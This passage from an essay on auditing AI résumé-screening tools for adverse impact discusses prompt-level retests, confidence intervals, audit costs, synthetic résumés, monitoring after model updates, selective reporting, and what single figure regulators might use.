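An employer whose prompt is unusual learns little from the average. The plan therefore required a retest with 1,000 new résumés for any prompt that scored below 0.8. The retest counts only towards the verdict on that prompt, because replacing only the low scores would raise the average.

| What the audit tests | Ratio | 90% interval | Verdict |
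|---|---|---|---|
| Average over customers' prompts | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.92 | pass |
| The prompt that scored 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.88 | undecided |
| The prompt that scored 0.77, after the retest | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.77 | fail |

The vendor can make its claim if it also reports that one of the ten prompts failed, but it can't claim that failing prompts are rare, because their true share could plausibly be as high as 39%. Even if all ten prompts had passed, the share could still be as high as 26%. Showing that fewer than 5% of prompts fail would take 59 prompts with no failures.

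The verdict covers yes-or-no answers only. If the tool can also rank candidates, the auditor has to test ranking separately, rotating the order in which candidates are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise say their results apply only to the format and wording they tested.

### Cost, realism and updates

If each call uses 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) at $3 per million, 8,000 calls cost $36, though a model that reasons at length would cost more. Collecting prompts, preparing résumés and checking them takes much more of the budget than the calls do.

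Testing every combination of settings is rarely worth the money. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the predicted standard error by 49% and took nine times as many calls. Testing every combination, at 120 times the original cost, reduced it by only another 5%. Simson and colleagues tested 61,440 ways of building a model and found that a random 1% of them was enough to identify the few choices that mattered most, though the sample ranked the minor ones poorly.

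A more serious objection is that invented résumés are too uniform, though larger and more varied sets help. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 1,073 résumés for 232 job titles, built from standard descriptions of job tasks and paired with real job postings. Past applications with the names changed are even better when an employer can share them. Neither replaces ratios calculated from an employer's actual decisions, which also reflect real differences between applicants.

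An audit's verdict also goes out of date quickly, because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) raises this problem about research on such models. A new version can reverse a gap between groups, as happened with OpenAI's models in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Since a full audit after every update may be impractical, the employer could run a smaller check each month by resending a fixed set of borderline résumés and comparing the share of decisions that changed with the share that usually differs between repeated calls to the same version. If clearly more decisions changed than usual, or if the gap between groups has moved, the employer should repeat the full audit.

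Regular retesting brings back the problem of selective reporting. A tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.8 should pass a well-designed audit only about 5% of the time, but over twelve independent monthly audits it has a 46% chance of passing at least once. The employer should therefore publish every result.

### One number for regulators

A regulator who oversees thousands of employers can't study ten ratios and their intervals for every employer. The four-fifths rule has lasted partly because anyone can apply it, and New York City's audits show how much can go wrong even with a simple calculation. But Raghavan and Kim object that the rule is too crude to identify which practices deserve scrutiny.

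If regulators need one number, the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval would be better than the ratio. For the invented tool, the lower end is 0.85, which a regulator can compare with the usual threshold of 0.8. Testing few applications or prompts lowers this number, so a vendor gains nothing from a small audit. The number doesn't show that one prompt failed, so the audit should also report the share of prompts that failed.

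Treating an undecided audit as a failure to show compliance would put the burden of proof on the company. In court, the plaintiff usually has to rule out chance. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its system is fair should have to meet the same standard for its own evidence. That seems reasonable for a vendor who advertises an audit. It would be harsher on a small employer with one prompt, few applicants and no statistician, which would probably have to rely on the vendor to test its prompt.
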